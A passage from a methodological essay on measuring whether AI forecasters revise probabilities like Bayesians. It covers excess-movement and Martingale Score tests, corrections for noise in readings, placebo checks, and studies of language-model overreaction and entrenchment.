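Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index gave a similar result. These contracts pay out according to the index's level on a fixed date, so their prices imply probabilities for different levels. Between 1996 and 2018, the implied probabilities moved too much until about ten trading days before the payout date, and then slightly too little. The slope s was 0.68. Option prices also reflect investors' dislike of risk, but adjusting for this raised the slope only to 0.73.

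A researcher can split an AI forecaster's revisions in the same way, but has to sort them by something known in advance. Sorting them by how much uncertainty fell would group the forecaster's most confident moves together, whether or not they were justified. Sorting by time to the actual resolution has a similar problem on a question such as whether a minister will resign by June. If the minister resigns in April, nobody knew in March that only a month remained. The researcher can use time to the deadline instead, because the deadline is known from the start.

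Closeness to the deadline is also a poor guide to signal strength on some questions. For example, a committee vote may settle a bill's fate three months before the deadline. Before treating early news as weak and late news as strong, the researcher should check that average uncertainty reduction rises as the deadline approaches.

### Correlation between successive revisions

A simpler test asks whether the last revision predicts the next one:

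today's revision = a + c × yesterday's revision + error

A Bayesian has c = 0. If c is positive, rises tend to follow rises, as with a forecaster that takes several days to fully account for a news story. If c is negative, the forecaster tends to reverse its revisions, perhaps because it overreacts and then corrects. The economist William Nordhaus made this a standard check on economic forecasts in the 1980s. The check has to include every question, whatever its outcome, because keeping only the elections that the gaffe-prone politician won would make a perfect forecaster look slow to update.

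The calculation also has to allow for revisions of very different sizes, because forecasts near 0% or 100% usually change little, while those near 50% can change a lot. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated sets of 100 perfectly Bayesian paths, an ordinary correlation test rejected 67% of the sets, and two standard tests that use several earlier revisions rejected all of them. Standard errors that allow for changing variance fixed the problem.

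They then compared this corrected test with the movement test and with a check on whether the average revision was zero. The table gives the share of simulated datasets in which each test detected a problem, using 100 paths with signals that were 75% accurate.

| Forecaster | Movement test | Correlation with the last revision | Average revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence has 1.2 times its proper weight | 62% | 14% | 3% |
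| Evidence has 0.85 times its proper weight | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Earlier log odds have 0.95 times their proper weight | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Earlier log odds have 1.2 times their proper weight | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Correct updating from 60% instead of 50% | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The movement test works best for the first four faults because they push forecasts towards or away from 50%, regardless of the previous revision. As Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge, the correlation test would probably work better for a forecaster that overreacts one day and corrects itself the next. But its result depends on the length of the period used. A model that takes a week to correct itself may show no correlation from one day to the next. The average revision is the best way to detect a general lean towards yes or no.

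### Forecast errors and revisions

Once the questions have resolved, the researcher can also test whether each revision was too large or too small by looking at what remained to be corrected:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + error

Here the outcome is 1 or 0. Suppose a model raises its forecast from 40% to 60% on many questions, and half of those events happen. The average error, outcome minus forecast, is −10 points after a 20-point rise, so b is −0.5 and the model overreacted. If 70% of the events happen, b is +0.5 and the model didn't move far enough. If 60% happen, b is 0, as it would be for a Bayesian.

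Economists usually associate this regression with Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, who used it on forecasts of variables such as inflation. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) explains that a positive b for one forecaster suggests underreaction, but a positive b for an average of forecasters may only mean that information reaches them unevenly. If five copies of a model run separate searches and only two find an important article, their average will move too little even if each copy updates correctly on what it read. The regression should therefore use each copy's own forecasts.

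In forecasts of company sales, the same paper found that errors rose with revisions of small to moderate size, which indicates underreaction, but that large revisions followed a different pattern. Fitting small and large revisions separately would reveal such a difference in an AI forecaster.

This test also needs many resolved questions, because a yes-or-no outcome is a very noisy measure of the right probability. For forecasts near 50%, the forecast error has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points. If revisions have a standard deviation of 10 points, b has a standard error of 0.25 with 400 independent questions, which is barely small enough to detect the overreaction in the example.

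Researchers have applied the regression to language models, though on numerical series. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) adapted an experiment designed for people. The model received the last 40 values of a random series as text and forecast the next two changes. The six versions of the series ranged from ones in which shocks faded quickly to one in which they were permanent. The coefficient b was negative in all six, so the model overreacted to recent values, most strongly when shocks faded fastest. People had shown the same pattern. Bini and colleagues also found overreaction in smaller models, using charts of similar series.

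An earlier study, *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023), compared GPT's expectations with a quarterly survey of professional forecasters for 13 economic series. GPT's revisions were correlated with the professionals' revisions for most of the series. The study then used GPT's expectations to predict the professionals' forecast errors and found a positive relationship, consistent with the professionals underreacting. That regression doesn't measure whether GPT itself revised its expectations too much.

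Neither study used probability paths for events. A model that overreacts to the latest number in a series may be projecting a trend, so it may not overreact to news such as a minister's resignation.

### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues tested the martingale property in language models by checking whether a model's current probability predicts its next revision. They fitted the line

new probability − old probability = β₀ + β₁ × old probability + error

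and called β₁ the Martingale Score. A Bayesian's score is zero on average. A positive score means that higher probabilities tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones, which He and colleagues interpret as entrenchment.

The score is closely related to excess movement. If the average revision is zero,

average excess movement per revision = −2 × Martingale Score × variance of the old probabilities

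A positive score means the forecasts moved too little for the uncertainty removed, and a negative score means they moved too much. If the average revision isn't zero, a positive score doesn't guarantee that forecasts on both sides of 50% are moving away from it. They could all be falling, with those below 50% falling faster.

He and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and the Scout and Maverick versions of Llama 4. The models answered forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, judged disputed opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and predicted whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. Each model ran with no special instructions, with a prompt that encouraged critical thinking, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing view. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt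 had positive scores. The three negative scores all came from paper acceptance questions with the prompt to argue for the existing view, although one would expect that prompt to produce the most entrenchment.

Forecasting had the lowest average score, 0.037, compared with 0.103 for the disputed opinions and 0.086 for the papers. At that score, if one question starts at 80% and another at 30%, the first revision will on average be 1.85 points higher on the 80% question. The score applies to a single step of reasoning, so the effect can accumulate. If it persisted for ten steps, the gap would grow from 50 points to about 72.

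Much of the forecasting average came from the prompt that told models to defend their view. Without those runs, the average of the tabulated scores is about 0.025. The reasoning method also mattered. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. DeepSeek R1, the only model in the group trained specifically to reason at length, showed less entrenchment overall than the others, which is some reason to doubt that the results apply to the reasoning models of late 2026.

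The probabilities came from GPT-4o acting as a judge, not directly from the models. It read the complete list of reasoning steps and gave its own probability before the first step and after each later one. The score therefore measures how the reasoning would change an observer's probability estimates, and the judge could see the conclusion while rating the beginning. Two human raters did the same task on about 20 problems, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. These correlations make GPT-4o's ratings credible as a reading of the text, but they don't show that the models would have stated the same probabilities.

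He and colleagues also found that setups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. In step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the result of always answering 50%, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one above 0.25. The association remained after they controlled for the domain, model, prompt and reasoning method. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning was just correcting first answers that were too cautious. But the comparison is between setups, so something else about a setup could have caused both the entrenchment and the errors. The models compared also forecast about as well as always answering 50%.

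The experiment measured how forecasts changed during reasoning, not how they responded to news. No new article arrived between steps, and He and colleagues left the use of outside evidence to future work. A model could reach a more extreme forecast by reasoning on Monday and still react correctly to Tuesday's poll. Its entrenchment is therefore compatible with the excess movement Augenblick and Rabin found in people, whose forecasts changed over weeks as events unfolded.

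To apply the score to a probability path, the researcher uses the stated probability on each date to predict the revision by the next date, across many questions. Random error in the earlier probability lowers the score, because a probability that is too high by chance will usually fall by the next date. A positive score is therefore hard to attribute to noise, but a negative score is not clear evidence of overreaction.

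### When the model's own answers are the only data

A different kind of martingale test gives the model no outside information. Suppose a model gives answer A to a multiple-choice question with a probability of 60%. It answers once, reads its own answer, and answers again. The first answer provides no new evidence, so the probability of A on the second answer should still be 60% when averaged over the possible first answers, though it may be higher after an A and lower after a B.

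Falck, Wang and Holmes applied this idea in 2024 in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They studied how models continue from examples in a prompt, using artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that Falck and colleagues found violations of the martingale property and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

The later study used ordinary multiple-choice questions instead. It had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answer a commonsense question many times in sequence, and calculated the exact probability of each option at every step. On average, these probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given in separate conversations removed most of the drift.

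A stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. The average could stay at 60% while every sequence at 80% was about to fall and every sequence at 40% was about to rise. The experiment also involves no evidence about the world, so neither the early drift nor the later stability shows how a forecaster would respond to a poll. But the drift is a reason to record each reading of a probability path in a separate conversation, since later readings in the same conversation may be affected by the model's earlier answers.

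## Telling overreaction from noise and from rational volatility

Suppose that if researchers asked a model thousands of times a day how likely a bill is to pass, its answers would average 50% every day for a month. A researcher who asks only once a day might record 53%, 46%, 51% and 57%. Most tests of updating will count these changes as overreaction, even though the model's underlying estimate has not changed.

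### How noise imitates overreaction

The change between two readings has three parts:

recorded change = true change + new noise − old noise

If noise is independent across readings and has standard deviation σ, it adds an average of 2σ² to movement at each step, σ² from each of the two readings. With σ at 0.05 (5 percentage points), that is 0.005 per step and 0.15 over 30 daily steps. A Bayesian's expected movement over a whole path equals its opening uncertainty, which is 0.25 at most, when the question opens at 50%. In that case, noise would raise the Bayesian's average recorded movement to about 0.40, or 1.6 times the opening uncertainty. Averaging five independent readings a day cuts the noise's contribution to 0.03 and the ratio to 1.12.

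Noise inflates the ratio less when forecasts quickly approach 0 or 100%, where there is little room for it. Augenblick and Rabin simulated 20 fairly strong signals, with noise of about 5 points at a forecast of 50%, and the ratio rose only to 1.084. The effect can be larger for a question that stays near 50% for weeks. Rounding had no consistent effect in their simulations. Rounding to the nearest 5% gave ratios from 0.986 to 1.050, depending on how accurate the signals were.

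They also asked whether noise could explain the ratio of 1.20 in human forecasters. The noise would have needed a standard deviation of 13 points at a forecast of 50%, which they considered implausible. This argument doesn't apply to AI forecasters that update daily, because noise builds up over many more steps than in that study, where people made only about two forecasts per event. On a 30-step path near 50%, noise with a standard deviation of 2.9 points is enough to produce a ratio of 1.2, and *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* found about 4 points of variation between runs.

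Recording forecasts less often reduces the effect of noise, which adds to movement at every reading. Weekly readings over the same month would reduce the noise contribution from 0.15 to about 0.02. Augenblick and Rabin kept only the first trade in each minute of their data from the betting exchange Betfair. When they also dropped trades smaller than 10% of the average size, the ratio fell to 1.004.

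Noise pushes the Martingale Score in the direction of overreaction too. The score comes from a regression of the next revision on the current probability. If today's reading is too high by chance, the current probability is too high and the next revision is too low by the same amount. For a Bayesian, this gives

expected Martingale Score = −σ² / (variance of true probabilities + σ²)

which is minus the noise's share of the variance in the recorded probabilities. Noise made up only about 4% of the variance in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, but even that would give a Bayesian a score of −0.04, enough to cancel the average of +0.037 that He and colleagues found in forecasting.

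He and colleagues did not correct for noise, so their positive scores may understate entrenchment by an amount that is hard to estimate. When they had DeepSeek V3 judge the same reasoning, its readings correlated at 0.78 with GPT-4o's. If all the disagreement were independent random error at each step, split equally between the judges, it would have lowered the score by about 0.22. But much of the disagreement probably came from lasting differences in how the judges read a problem, which cancel out when one reading is subtracted from the next.

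The table shows how noise of 5 points affects a perfect Bayesian's results, assuming standard deviations of 25 points for recorded probabilities across questions and 10 points for true revisions.

| Test | Bias from noise | One reading a day | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess movement over 30 steps | 2σ² per step | +0.15 | +0.03 |
| Martingale Score | −σ² / (variance of true probabilities + σ²) | −0.04 | −0.01 |
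| Today's revision on yesterday's | −σ² / (variance of true revisions + 2σ²) | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| Forecast error on the latest revision | −σ² / (variance of true revisions + 2σ²) | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| Event regression on the strength of the news | None on average | 0 | 0 |

Noise in the readings doesn't bias the slope in the event regression, because it is unrelated to how strong a separate rater judged the news to be. It only widens the margin of error. Near 50%, the noise in a revision between single readings is about 0.28 in log odds. With 100 news items whose strengths have a standard deviation of 0.5, this noise alone would put a Bayesian's estimated slope anywhere between about 0.89 and 1.11. Errors in the ratings flatten the slope, so the researcher has to handle the two kinds of error separately.

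Economists have the same difficulty with surveys. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) shows that a direct test of whether people's expectations are rational will wrongly reject rationality if the recorded beliefs contain even a tiny measurement error. The paper proposes another test that tolerates noise up to a limit, which depends on how unpredictable the outcome is.

### Correcting for noise

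A researcher with only one reading per date can still correct both statistics. Akke and colleagues worked out how after Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the bias while searching for bugs. (The model's own proposed fix did not remove all of it.)

For the Martingale Score, they use the previous probability to avoid the shared noise:

corrected score = covariance(next revision, previous probability) / covariance(current probability, previous probability)

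If the current reading is Tuesday's, the next revision is the change from Tuesday to Wednesday, and the previous probability is Monday's. The noise in Monday's reading isn't in Tuesday's or Wednesday's, so it no longer creates a false relationship between Monday's probability and the revision.

The movement correction works because successive revisions share a reading. If Tuesday's reading is too high by chance, the revision from Monday is too high and the revision to Wednesday is too low. A Bayesian's true revisions are uncorrelated, so the product of two successive recorded revisions averages −σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in a reading. Multiplying this average by −2 gives 2σ², the amount to subtract from the movement at each step. If the estimate is negative, Akke and colleagues subtract nothing.

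They tested the corrections on a simulated agent that updated perfectly, and added about as much noise as they had estimated in their language model data. Over 300 simulated runs, the Martingale Score was −0.035 before correction and +0.002 after. Excess movement per step fell from 0.024 to −0.001. Neither corrected figure differed significantly from zero, and this held when many of the beliefs were close to 0 or 100%.

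Akke and colleagues then applied the corrections to five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models chose batches of chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds, seeing the earlier results each time. A judge model read their reasoning and estimated the probability that each option, such as a particular solvent, belonged to the best combination. All five models overreacted on all six datasets in this analysis. Beliefs moved about three times as far at the first update as at later ones. The models still overreacted when the prompt replaced chemical names with generic labels or removed the chemistry altogether.

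This doesn't contradict the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because their models received no new evidence between steps.

The corrections assume that the noise averages zero whatever the true belief, and that the noise on one date is unrelated to the noise on the next. Fresh daily forecasts could violate the second assumption if the same misleading article appeared in the search results for several days and then disappeared. The corrected score would then still lean towards overreaction. The corrections also remove a real overreaction that lasts only a day, because it produces the same jump and reversal as noise.

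The corrections also don't fix a judge that consistently exaggerates. If a judge doubled all the log odds, it would turn 70% into 84% and 90% into 99%. Later beliefs would tend to fall back towards 50%, as they do after an overreaction. Akke and colleagues found that the judged beliefs were overconfident, but could not tell whether the model or the judge was responsible. They got the same result without a judge, by inferring beliefs from the models' choices. But with that method, a model that tried one solvent in one round and another in the next, just to learn about both, would also seem to have changed its beliefs.

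The study is a good reason to expect overreaction in some settings, but it is unclear how far the finding applies to news such as a poll or a resignation. In the experiments, the model formed its opening belief before seeing any data, and the evidence was measurements it had chosen to collect. An AI forecaster usually reads the news before its first forecast, and later evidence arrives as text, often after days with nothing new.

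A forecast log with two independent readings per date allows a simpler correction. For one step, excess movement is (2p − 1)(p − q), where p is the current probability and q the next one. The bias arises because the same noisy reading of p appears twice. The researcher can use a different reading in each place:

excess movement = (2 × reading A − 1) × (reading B − next reading)

If the noise in the three readings is independent, the result is right on average. This version also keeps a real one-day overreaction, because both of that day's readings contain it.

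### Noise as a nuisance and as a failure

Whether to remove the noise depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone studying how a model weighs evidence would remove it, because it doesn't show whether the model gave a poll too much weight. But the noise matters in a study of how forecasts affect users, since a person who asks for one forecast a day has no way to average it out. If the forecast rises from 45% to 55% because the model happened to reason differently, that person may buy insurance that seemed unnecessary the day before.

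Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge both views. They suggest that if large fluctuations are random changes in what a person really believes, it may be right to conclude that the person isn't Bayesian. The same ambiguity arises in surveys of people. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) notes that some of the noise in stated expectations is ordinary measurement error, and some arises because people have little idea about what they are forecasting.

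Other researchers count noise itself as a forecasting failure. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) attribute differences in Brier scores to bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low, information is variation in the forecasts that tracks outcomes, and noise is variation that does not. They trained versions of one model with different scoring rules and found that versions with similar accuracy could have different mixtures of the three. Averaging forecasts would help a noisy version much more than a biased one.

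*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) found that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search lowered its Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.152 to 0.142. Averaging also cut the squared inconsistency between its probabilities for an event and for the event's opposite by 76%, which suggests that much of its apparent incoherence was noise. If the runs were independent, the improvement in Brier score implies that a single run had a standard deviation of about 10.5 percentage points. Over 30 daily steps, that much noise would add 0.66 to movement, more than twice the largest possible opening uncertainty.

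A large set of questions doesn't make single forecasts reliable. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that accuracy still varied a good deal between runs on 1,610 questions when it used one forecast per question.

It therefore makes sense to report excess movement both with and without the correction. If the ratio is 1.5 for single readings and 1.05 after correction, the model's average response to evidence is nearly right, but anyone relying on single answers will see far too much movement. Repeating the search as well as the answer can lower the corrected figure further, because differences between search results then count as noise.

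### Predictable drift in deadline questions

Some forecast paths look wrong even without noise. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2022) discusses questions about whether an event, such as the death of a head of state, will happen by a certain date. The forecast should fall a little each day that nothing happens, as in the earlier example of a minister who might resign.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the minister will resign within 30 days, with the same risk every day. If there has been no resignation by day d, the forecast should be

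1 − 0.7^((30 − d)/30)

This gives 21% on day 10, 16% on day 15 and 11% on day 20. An observer could have predicted the fall, and might think the forecaster should have started at 16%. But there is also a 16% chance that the minister resigns in the first 15 days, which would take the forecast to 100%. The expected forecast for day 15 is therefore

0.163 × 100% + 0.837 × 16.3% = 30%

If the minister stays, total movement over the 30 days is only about 0.003, although uncertainty falls by 0.21. If the minister resigns, movement averages about 0.70. The minister stays in 70% of paths and resigns in 30%, so average movement is 0.21, which matches the fall in uncertainty, as it should. Studying only the questions where the minister stays would make the forecaster look too slow to update, as with the politician who avoids gaffes, while studying only the resignations would make it look as if it should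 have foreseen them.

A steady trend is also common without a deadline effect. In one of Lewis's examples, a forecaster gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president in 2022. If Macron really was the favourite, the next piece of news was more likely to be good for him than bad. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average change is zero, but the forecast rises two times out of three.

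So a trend is only weak evidence that a forecaster updates too slowly. Lewis suggests checking calibration across many questions instead. A slow updater's opening forecasts may be well calibrated while its later ones become increasingly underconfident. For example, events it puts at 70% shortly before the deadline might happen 85% of the time.

The same reasoning applies when a human crowd moves towards a model's forecast. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives ten events a 90% chance each, and a model gives them 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on each of those nine the crowd moves in the model's direction. The model was overconfident and has a worse Brier score than the crowd, even though it seems to have been ahead of the crowd nine times out of ten.

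### Reversals, hindsight and selection

A forecast that rises on one story and falls on the next may have been right both times. In the earlier example of the bill, the correct forecast falls from 62.5% to 25% if no schedule follows the leak, but the rise after the leak was still justified.

The final outcome can also mislead. If a forecaster correctly moves from 40% to 67% on a hundred questions, about 33 of those events will not happen, and each will look like an overreaction to the news. The same problem limits Karkar and Chopra's examples of models misled by rumours. To show overreaction, a researcher would need all the forecasts that followed rumours, including those where the rumour was true.

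Selecting the largest moves creates a different problem, because it makes noise look like overreaction. Suppose a perfect Bayesian's true daily revisions have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the revisions and noise are independent and normally distributed, a recorded rise of 15 points contains a true rise of only 2.3 points on average. The next day, the recorded forecast will fall by 6.4 points on average, which looks like the correction of an overreaction.

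Without noise, a Bayesian's biggest jumps would not predict a reversal, because the next revision averages zero whatever came before. But selecting whole paths because they swung a lot would still bias the movement test, so the selection rule should use only what was known beforehand. For example, Betfair offers separate bets on a home win, an away win and a draw in football, and Augenblick and Rabin kept the one whose first price was closest to 50%. They warn against choosing the bet with the most trading over the whole game, since heavy trading may accompany large price movements.

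### Bad starting points

A model can also fail these tests because its opening forecast was wrong, even if it updates correctly on all later evidence. That evidence will tend to move the forecast towards the probability the model should have started with. Forecasts that start too close to 50% will therefore tend to move away from it, as with entrenchment, and those that start too far from 50% will tend to move back towards it, as with overreaction.

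Suppose a model starts at 65% on questions where the right probability is 80%, and at 35% where it is 20%. Early news moves its average forecasts to 68% and 32%. The gap between the groups has grown from 30 points to 36, which gives a Martingale Score of 6/30, or +0.20. That is more than five times the average He and colleagues found in forecasting, but it arises here because the model was too cautious at the start, not because it tends to favour its existing view.

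An overconfident opening belief might also explain part of the large first update that Akke and colleagues found. The models still showed overreaction in later rounds, but a bad starting point can affect those rounds too, because a few results don't fully correct it.

The most direct check is whether the opening forecasts are calibrated. If events that the model first puts at 65% happen 80% of the time, the starting point is at least part of the problem. Dropping the first revision helps only if that revision corrected most of the error. The event regression is a better test, because a given piece of evidence should cause the same shift in log odds from any starting point. In an experiment, the researcher can also state a well-supported base rate in the prompt and see whether the apparent entrenchment disappears.

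### Using placebo items to separate the causes

Placebo items can separate noise from a reaction to irrelevant news. The researcher runs the forecast twice with nothing changed, then again with a placebo added. Noise should make forecasts rise about as often as they fall, so a consistent rise after placebos has another cause.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, used both controls with forecasters built on small open models. When they repeated the forecasts with nothing changed, one forecaster's probabilities moved by an average of 6 points in either direction, and 12% of its forecasts crossed 50%. Adding five balanced articles to each question raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 points in the three forecasters they tested. This rise is unlikely to be noise because it is averaged over 500 questions. The forecasters may have treated additional coverage as a sign that the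 event would happen, or the articles may not have been completely neutral.

An average shift of zero would not show that the model had ignored the placebos, because some might have raised its forecasts and others lowered them. The spread of the shifts can reveal this. Suppose the shifts after placebos have a standard deviation of 9 points, while the differences between identical runs have one of 7.1. If the reactions are independent of the noise, they have a standard deviation of

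√(9² − 7.1²) = 5.5 points

The model is then reacting to irrelevant text, even though its reactions cancel out on average.

The table lists patterns a researcher might find in a forecast log, what could cause them, and how to tell the causes apart.

| Pattern | Possible causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too much movement, or a negative Martingale Score | Overreaction, noise, forgotten evidence, or opening forecasts too far from 50% | Correct for noise, check the calibration of opening forecasts, then run the event regression |
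| A jump on a day with no recorded news | Noise, different search results, leaked information, or an event missing from the record | Rerun with the same documents, then with a new search, and read what the search found |
| A jump that reverses the next day | Noise, a brief overreaction, or new evidence in the other direction | Take several readings on the day of the jump, and look for news on the day of the reversal |
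| A rise on average after placebo items | A reaction to the amount of coverage, or placebos that contain evidence | Have blind raters score the placebos again, and try stories with the key fact reversed |
| Placebo shifts of zero on average but with a wide spread | Noise, or reactions to irrelevant details | Compare the spread with that of identical reruns |
| A steady fall while nothing happens | A deadline getting closer, or slow updating | Compare the fall with the one a constant risk implies, and include questions where the event happened |
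| High forecasts keep rising and low ones keep falling | Entrenchment, underreaction, or opening forecasts too close to 50% | Check the calibration of opening forecasts, then run the event regression |
| A large move towards an outcome that did not happen | Overreaction, or a sound forecast with an unlikely outcome | Count the outcomes after all similar moves, including those that look right in hindsight |

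## Checking whether better updating gives better forecasts

If two forecasters differ only in how they weigh polls, the one that weighs them correctly will have better Brier scores on average. But forecasters that update differently usually differ in other ways too. He and colleagues' finding that Brier scores were worse where Martingale Scores were further from zero is therefore weaker evidence that better updating improves forecasts. Stronger evidence comes from following the same people over many questions, or from changing how a model updates while giving it the same information.

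### Small revisions and skilled people

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 volunteers in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers chose among 481 geopolitical questions and could revise their forecasts at any time.

The researchers measured how often people revised, how much they changed their forecasts each time, and how often they re-entered the same number. Someone who enters 25%, enters 25% again, then changes to 45% and later 9% has made three distinct forecasts, with an average revision of 28 points. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question and moved 20 points at a time.

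To see whether these habits predicted skill, the researchers split each person's questions in half at random, measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other. Small revisions predicted accuracy better than intelligence tests did, and frequent revisions also predicted it. People who made small, frequent revisions had a Brier score of 0.292, against 0.432 for those who made large, infrequent ones. (This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, and a constant 50% scores 0.5.)

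This doesn't show that smaller revisions make anyone more accurate. People who made small revisions were already more accurate on their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Revision size also no longer predicted accuracy in the last third of the time a question was open. How often people revised was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecast but strongly related to the accuracy of their last. Frequent revision therefore probably helps, although people who revised often also read more news.

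Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated each person's forecasts with every revision made smaller or larger. For example, shrinking revisions to 70% of their original size changes a series of forecasts from 25%, 45% and 9% to 25%, 39% and 14%. Shrinking everyone's revisions made the Brier scores of their last forecasts up to 4% worse, while enlarging the revisions by 20% to 30% improved the scores by 0.3%.

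The same people's forecasts had too much movement on average, which seems to contradict this result. But multiplying every revision by k gives

new last forecast = first forecast + k × (old last forecast − first forecast)

as long as no forecast hits 0 or 100%. The simulation therefore tests only whether the total move from first to last was large enough. Someone who goes from 50% to 90%, down to 20% and back to 60% has swung a great deal, but the total move of 10 points may still be too small.

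The tournament also included an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the volunteers received about an hour of training. The training made their revisions 12% smaller and their forecasts more accurate. A statistical analysis attributed 29% of the gain in accuracy to the smaller revisions. However, the training also taught people to start from base rates, which would improve their first forecasts and leave less to revise. The researchers warn against simply advising forecasters to make small updates. An AI forecaster limited to 5 points per revision would look like a skilled human but still be wrong whenever important news arrived.

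### A written summary and an explicit calculation

Murphy compared two ways of updating on the same evidence. The main system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, has a model search for information in up to ten steps. At each step, the model rewrites a short record of its probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and any open questions. It doesn't use a formula to get the new probability from the old one. Adding this record improved the score by 3.0 points out of 100 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference with GPT-5.4.

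The explicit version applies Bayes' rule to ratings of the search results:

final log odds = starting log odds + α × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Each λ is the estimated strength of the evidence from one search, and α is a tempering coefficient, usually below 1, that scales down every λ to offset double counting. With α at one third, the three reports of one leak in the earlier example count as a single report, and the forecast rises from 40% to the correct 62.5%. But if the searches return only one report, the same α raises the forecast to just 47.5%. A single coefficient can correct for the average amount of repetition, but it weakens every report equally, whether or not that report repeats another. It also can't correct a rating with the wrong sign. *BayesPath* (2026), which describes a system for examining pathology slides, therefore combines tempering with corrections for a model's preferred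 answers and for diagnoses it systematically confuses.

Murphy replayed the evidence from 80 questions through both versions. The Brier scores below are converted from Murphy's 100-point scale.

| Method | Best α | Brier score | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model revises its record and probability | – | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| Bayes' rule, rating summaries in light of earlier evidence | 0.35 | 0.117 | 0.103 |
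| Bayes' rule, rating each set of raw results alone | 0.05 | 0.136 | 0.114 |
| Bayes' rule, rating raw results after all earlier raw results | 0 | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Starting probability, with no evidence | – | 0.136 | 0.117 |

The best explicit version achieved only about two-fifths of the improvement the model made by revising its own record, even though Murphy had chosen α to suit these questions. In the fourth row, the best α was zero, so the forecast was most accurate when it ignored the ratings. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the ratings, and a stronger model might narrow the gap.

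The comparison tests which method of updating gives better final forecasts, not whether either makes revisions of the right size. One run on the WorldAtlas question shows how much these two results can differ. The model went from 50% to 5%, then to 65%, where it stayed through several inconclusive searches. It finally dropped to 28% without finding anything new, because it connected earlier signs that the site used static maps. With the outcome (no) added, movement was 0.78, about three times the opening uncertainty. Yet this was the only one of five runs to recognise that the static maps mattered, and its final forecast was closer to the outcome than the five-run average of 57%.

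### Correct arithmetic with wrong likelihoods

Chen, Jörke and colleagues, at Apple and elsewhere, found a similar result in a broader set of experiments, reported in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026). They compared several ways for language models to incorporate evidence and measured how far each deviated from a Bayesian update, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

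The bill example, where the forecast should rise from 40% to 67%, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model overestimates the announcement's likelihood ratio as 9 instead of 3. Applying Bayes' rule exactly would raise its forecast to 86%, while a rule of thumb that uses only half the evidence strength would raise it to 67%. The second forecast fails a coherence test, but its expected Brier score is 0.22, compared with 0.26 for the coherent forecast. If the model had underestimated the ratio instead, using half the evidence strength would have made the forecast worse.

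A model's direct answer may also use information missing from its stated likelihoods. For example, the direct answer might account for two articles sharing a source, while the likelihoods treat each article as new evidence. A posterior calculated from those likelihoods would ignore the shared source.

Departures from Bayes' rule can still hurt performance, as they markedly did in *From Prompts to Posteriors* for models that answered without reasoning. The likelihoods probably explain the difference. Better arithmetic should bring a model closer to the correct posterior when researchers can calculate one, but it can make the model more consistently wrong when the model has to judge for itself how probable a resignation or a speech would be under each outcome.

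### Teaching a model to update

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), training changed how models learned from evidence. In each of five rounds, the models recommended one of three flights to a simulated user. They were then shown which flight the user wanted, from which they could infer preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. An exact Bayesian program was the standard for comparison.

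The researchers trained one copy of each model on the correct choices and another on the Bayesian program's best guesses, which were often wrong in early rounds. Training on the guesses worked better. The correct choice in the first round depends on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet, so a model can't learn from it what to conclude from the available evidence.

| Forecaster | Correct after one round | Correct after five |
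|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Trained on correct choices | 50% | 61% |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Qiu and colleagues tested both updating and final accuracy. The models trained on a Bayesian program's guesses improved from round to round, agreed with the program about 80% of the time, and did better on hotel recommendations and web shopping. The Gemma version responded more to informative choices than to uninformative ones.

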